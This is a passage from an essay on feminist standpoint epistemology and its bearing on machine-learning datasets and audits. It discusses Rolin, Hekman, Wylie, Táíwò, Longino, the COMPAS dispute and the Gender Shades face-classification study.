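This explains how one partial view can be better than another. It doesn't help someone who doesn't know how the company works decide between Magnus and Henry. That person would need to find out who applied, whom the company promoted and where they went to school. The two men disagreed because Magnus took the question to be about his colleagues' attitudes and Henry took it to be about everything that leads to the job, much as ProPublica and Northpointe understood "biased" differently.

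In *The Bias Paradox in Feminist Standpoint Epistemology* (2006), the Finnish philosopher Kristina Rolin proposes a way to decide such disputes without a neutral judge. Rolin argues that justification depends on context. People may hold a belief by default, but once somebody gives a reason to doubt it, they have to defend it or change it. ProPublica and Northpointe could test each other's claims against the counts because neither doubted the counts. If a defence lawyer objects that arrests are a poor measure of crime, both will have to defend the counts too.

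Engqvist objects that on this view a justification can lose its connection with reality, since it depends on which challenges happen to come up. Doctors would have been justified in using the men-only list of warning signs as long as nobody asked about women. Rolin could accept this, since people can have good reasons for a false belief. But then it matters a great deal who can raise a challenge and who will listen.

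### Deciding who is below

Some critics argue that people with little power see certain things better. Hancox-Li and Kumar cite this argument in discussing machine learning. They add that because the people who build machine learning systems are so unrepresentative, others should be wary when those builders call a method universally better. That is a good reason to check the method, but it is not evidence that the method is worse.

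Standpoint theorists said that research starting from the lives of oppressed women gives a more objective account of society. The political theorist Susan Hekman made the best-known criticism of this claim in a 1997 article in the journal *Signs*, where she complained that its defenders "offer no argument as to why this is the case". If all knowledge is situated, the theorist's account of who oppresses whom is situated too, so it can't guarantee the theorist's other claims. Hekman also thought that taking the differences among women seriously would leave theorists with a potentially endless number of standpoints and little to say about women in general.

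Hartsock, Smith, Harding and the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins replied in the same journal. According to the philosopher Alison Wylie in *Why Standpoint Matters*, they all objected that critics kept reducing a standpoint to an individual's social location. Hartsock and Smith were appalled that anyone could read their arguments, which came from Marx, as being about women's inner nature. For Smith, the theory was mainly a way of doing research that starts from what insiders know, instead of imposing professional sociologists' categories on them. Collins (2003), in *Some group matters*, argues that a group's place in a hierarchy gives its members common challenges, which can lead them to see things in similar ways. On this account, Black women can share a standpoint without having the same personality or opinions.

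These replies deal better with the differences among women than with the missing argument. Common challenges explain why people might come to see things in similar ways, but not why they should see accurately. Wylie also points out that Hartsock, when answering critics, barely mentioned the psychoanalytic theory of infancy she had once used to partly explain women's outlook. That theory was the part of her argument most open to the charge of treating all women as alike.

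Wang and colleagues found that annotators from the same social group agreed only slightly more often than annotators from different groups, which gives Hekman some support. An engineer therefore can't get "the view of Black women" by hiring a few Black women to label comments. A standpoint theorist would reply that a quick label reflects an individual's social location, and that nobody should expect it to express a standpoint.

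It can also be hard to say who is below. Suppose a preacher from a small immigrant church posts that homosexuality is a sin, and a moderator has to decide whether to remove the post. The preacher belongs to a poor religious minority, and the gay readers who complain have suffered discrimination too. A rule to trust the view from below gives the moderator no answer. The moderator could say that the gay readers are below on this question because the post is about them. This may be right, but it requires a judgment about what the question is, and the preacher could reply that the question is religious freedom.

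Trusting a group's account of its oppression because the group is oppressed would be circular if that account were the only evidence of the oppression. Usually there is other evidence, such as wages, laws or arrest records. But evidence that a group is poor doesn't show that its members are right about how a dataset treats them, so someone still has to look at the dataset.

The British philosopher Susan Haack rejected both the idea of epistemic privilege and the call for politically committed research. She argued that politically committed research encourages people to look for reasons to support a conclusion they have already settled on, which is only pretending to inquire. She also described the "passes-for fallacy", the mistake of concluding that the whole idea of knowledge is a fraud because much of what has passed for knowledge was really prejudice. This is a useful warning for critics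 of data, because a long list of inaccurate datasets does not show that accuracy is a myth. Drawing up the list requires some idea of what an accurate dataset would contain.

Rolin, in *Philosophy of Science*, reports the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's answer that someone who wants to end sexual violence has reason to find out how common it is, and no reason to believe wishfully that it has stopped. Anderson accepts political values in research as long as they don't drive it towards a conclusion fixed in advance, and judges them partly by whether they lead researchers to a wider range of evidence that could support or undermine any side. The Emerson students who doubted the campus figures pass this test, since the anonymous surveys they consulted could have confirmed the colleges' numbers. But Anderson's example is a little too easy, because a campaigner may well wish to find that violence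 is common, since high figures attract money and attention.

### What a housekeeper knows

Another critic, Cassandra Pinnick, complained that standpoint theorists had produced no good evidence that their approach leads to better science. Wylie agrees that evidence should settle this. In *Why Standpoint Matters*, she argues that no group has an automatic advantage and that researchers have to find out which social positions help with which questions. She considers an account objective when it has some combination of familiar virtues, such as fitting the evidence in detail, applying widely and explaining a lot. A social position is an advantage if people who start from it tend to produce accounts with more of these virtues. People of any background can apply this standard, and it doesn't refer to anyone's identity.

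Wylie's main example is Blanche, the Black housekeeper in Barbara Neely's novel *Blanche on the Lam*, who works out a murder in the rich white family that employs her. The family talks in front of her as if she weren't there, and she sees their rubbish and their unmade beds. She can also check her suspicions with other domestic workers, who tell her about the family's debts and feuds. She therefore has more evidence than the police, and she has no interest in protecting the family's self-image. Since a novelist decides whether a character is right, the example shows how a low social position could help, but not how often it does.

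Wylie also sets limits on this advantage, since oppression often includes being shut out of education. Workers in a Mexican border factory know exactly how the managers speed up the work, but may not know why the company moved there from West Virginia. Haraway similarly says that views from below need as much criticism as any others and that seeing from there takes skill. Harding holds that starting from marginalised lives is necessary but not sufficient for the greatest objectivity (p. 57).

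Wylie's evidence from real research comes from archaeology. Mostly women brought questions about women and gender into the field, in the first generations in which they made up more than 20% of archaeologists. Nearly half of those at the first conference on the archaeology of gender, in 1989, said they had no affiliation with feminism. Wylie concludes that merely being women in a very masculine profession led some archaeologists to notice what others had missed. This is some evidence that location matters, though other things also changed in those years, including the women's movement outside the universities.

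A more direct test could adapt Karen Boyd's experiment on datasheets, in which engineers thought aloud about a dataset with planted problems. People from different backgrounds would examine the same file, and researchers would count the problems each group found. People with no stake in the answer would have to decide which problems were real, and the planted ones would have to include some that no group was likely to expect. Rolin says that her contextual view turns the claim of privilege into a hypothesis that people can test in this sort of way.

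### Deferring to whoever is in the room

If people with experience of a problem have an advantage in understanding it, outsiders may conclude that they should simply accept what those people say. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, author of *Elite Capture* (2022), calls this deference and thinks it usually helps the wrong people. He argues that the members of a marginalised group who get into a meeting at a university or a company are seldom typical of it, because they have passed through selective schools and jobs. Others in the meeting who defer to them may feel that they have listened to the group, although its worst-off members are absent. Táíwò also doubts that suffering reliably teaches people anything.

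A company might defer in this way by appointing a panel of "community representatives" to approve its training data. If the panelists are lawyers and academics, they may speak well for people who share their background, but they may know little about the warehouse workers whose speech the software misunderstands.

Táíwò's preferred example is Flint, Michigan, where officials insisted for more than a year that the tap water was safe. Residents had seen and smelled that something was wrong. They needed outsiders to test the water, not to agree with everything they believed about it, so they collected samples from their homes, and scientists at Virginia Tech found dangerous amounts of lead. Living in Flint gave the residents reason to investigate, and the laboratory results persuaded people who had never been there.

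Deference also gives outsiders an excuse not to learn. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, argues that people in dominant groups can achieve marginalised standpoints, so men can achieve a feminist one. If so, a male engineer can't excuse his failure to learn how a dataset treats women by saying that only women could know.

### Objectivity as organised criticism

The American philosopher Helen Longino privileges no position. She thinks objectivity belongs to communities more than to individuals, and comes in degrees. Rolin lists her four conditions for it: a community needs public places for criticism, it has to respond to the criticism, its members need shared standards to appeal to, and they need equal intellectual authority, except where they differ in expertise. Scientists always rely on background assumptions, and the people most likely to notice one are those whose values conflict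 with it. A varied community that takes criticism seriously will therefore notice more of these assumptions.

The dispute over COMPAS met these conditions fairly well. ProPublica published its data, the company replied in public, and mathematicians with no stake in the dispute explained why the two sides disagreed. The annotators whom Miceli and colleagues met in Argentina and Bulgaria, by contrast, had nowhere to publish objections to a client's categories, and nobody had a duty to answer them. On Longino's account, this makes the resulting datasets less objective, whatever the annotators' backgrounds.

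Public criticism is not enough if nobody acts on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Pamela Paxton's study of the indices that political scientists use to measure democracy. Universal suffrage is a key indicator, but researchers often counted a country as having it when all men could vote. Switzerland gave men the vote in 1848 and women the vote in federal elections in 1971, so counting women can move the date of its democracy by 123 years. Paxton published this criticism in 2000 and argued that the problem affects major findings, such as the claim that democracy spread in three waves. According to the encyclopedia, the indices have not changed in response. Anyone can confirm Paxton's point by checking the dates, without a special standpoint, but the community lacked what Longino calls uptake.

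Rolin reports two objections to Longino from other feminists. The first is that an account of the ideal community doesn't help a scientist who works in a bad one. The second is that a community that welcomes every perspective may have to welcome sexists, who can claim the rights of an ignored minority once most of their colleagues disagree with them. Longino's shared standards partly answer the second objection, since a community can refute a bad argument and need not keep funding it. But someone has to decide when the community has said enough, and established researchers have often dismissed good criticism by deciding they had said enough about it.

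In *25 Years of Feminist Empiricism and Standpoint Theory* (2010), the philosopher Kristen Intemann argued that the two schools had become very similar and should merge. The schools still disagreed about what kind of diversity a community needs. Intemann wants people from different social positions, because their experience makes them test assumptions harder. Antony takes Longino to want people with different beliefs, but would prefer people with different interests, so that no group with a common stake controls the result. Antony's suggestion is the easiest to apply to a dataset audit, since it is simpler to find out who pays an auditor than what the auditor believes. But it would not have exposed the assumption about arrests, which a company and a news organisation with opposite interests both accepted. People who live where the police make many arrests would have been more likely to question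 it.

### Gender Shades

The 2018 study *Gender Shades* by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru helps separate what a critic's position contributes from what evidence contributes. As a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Buolamwini, who is Black, found that face-tracking software did not detect her face but did detect a white mask. This is the kind of experience standpoint theorists have in mind. It was a reason to suspect a fault, but a single failure can have many causes, including poor lighting.

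Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, and sorted them by skin type and gender. They tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++. The programs' error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. A lighter-skinned man who doubted the result could have run the same photographs through the same programs and got the same numbers.

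It matters that Gender Shades combined skin type with gender. Suppose a program misclassifies 35% of darker-skinned women and 1% of everyone else, and the four groups are the same size. Its error rate is then 18% for all women and 18% for all darker-skinned people, so someone who looks at gender and skin type separately will underestimate the error rate for darker-skinned women by about half.

People could ask about such differences without having been missed by the software themselves. In 2012, Brendan Klare and colleagues, one of them from the FBI, reported that face recognition systems were less accurate for women and for Black people, though they examined sex and race separately. This counts against Harding's claim that research has to start from marginalised lives, if "start" means that someone living such a life must ask the question. It is compatible with the weaker claim that such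 people are more likely to ask it and to keep asking.

In 2019, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test. The three companies had reduced their error rates for darker-skinned women by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. A program from Amazon, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% of them. Amazon replied that guessing a person's gender is a different task from recognising who the person is, which is correct even though the company had an obvious interest in saying so.

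The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested the other task the same year, with 189 algorithms and about 18 million photographs. It counted false matches, in which an algorithm judges photographs of two people to be of the same person. In one-to-one comparisons, these were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Some algorithms from Asian companies showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the choice of training data matters. The fairest algorithms were also among the most accurate. These results are from 2019 and are a poor guide to the accuracy of today's systems, but they supported the suspicion behind the first audit with a different method and task. Government engineers could find the gap without having had Buolamwini's trouble with webcams.

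Philosophers of science often separate the discovery of an idea from its justification, and Harding calls her approach a "logic of discovery" (p. 56). The separation mostly works in this case, because Buolamwini's position helped to produce the question but the answer came from counting errors. Knowing her race gives no reason to be more or less confident in the figure of 34.7%.

Position also has some influence on justification, because somebody has to choose what to count. Buolamwini and Gebru classified skin with a six-point scale that a dermatologist had designed for white patients. They noted that it distinguishes lighter skin more finely than darker skin, so "darker-skinned" covers a wide range of people. They also used only two genders, because the programs they tested gave only two answers. Os Keyes argued the same year that such software leaves out transgender people by design. An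 audit that sorts everyone into men and women can measure how often a program agrees with that sorting, but it can't show what the program does to people the sorting doesn't fit.
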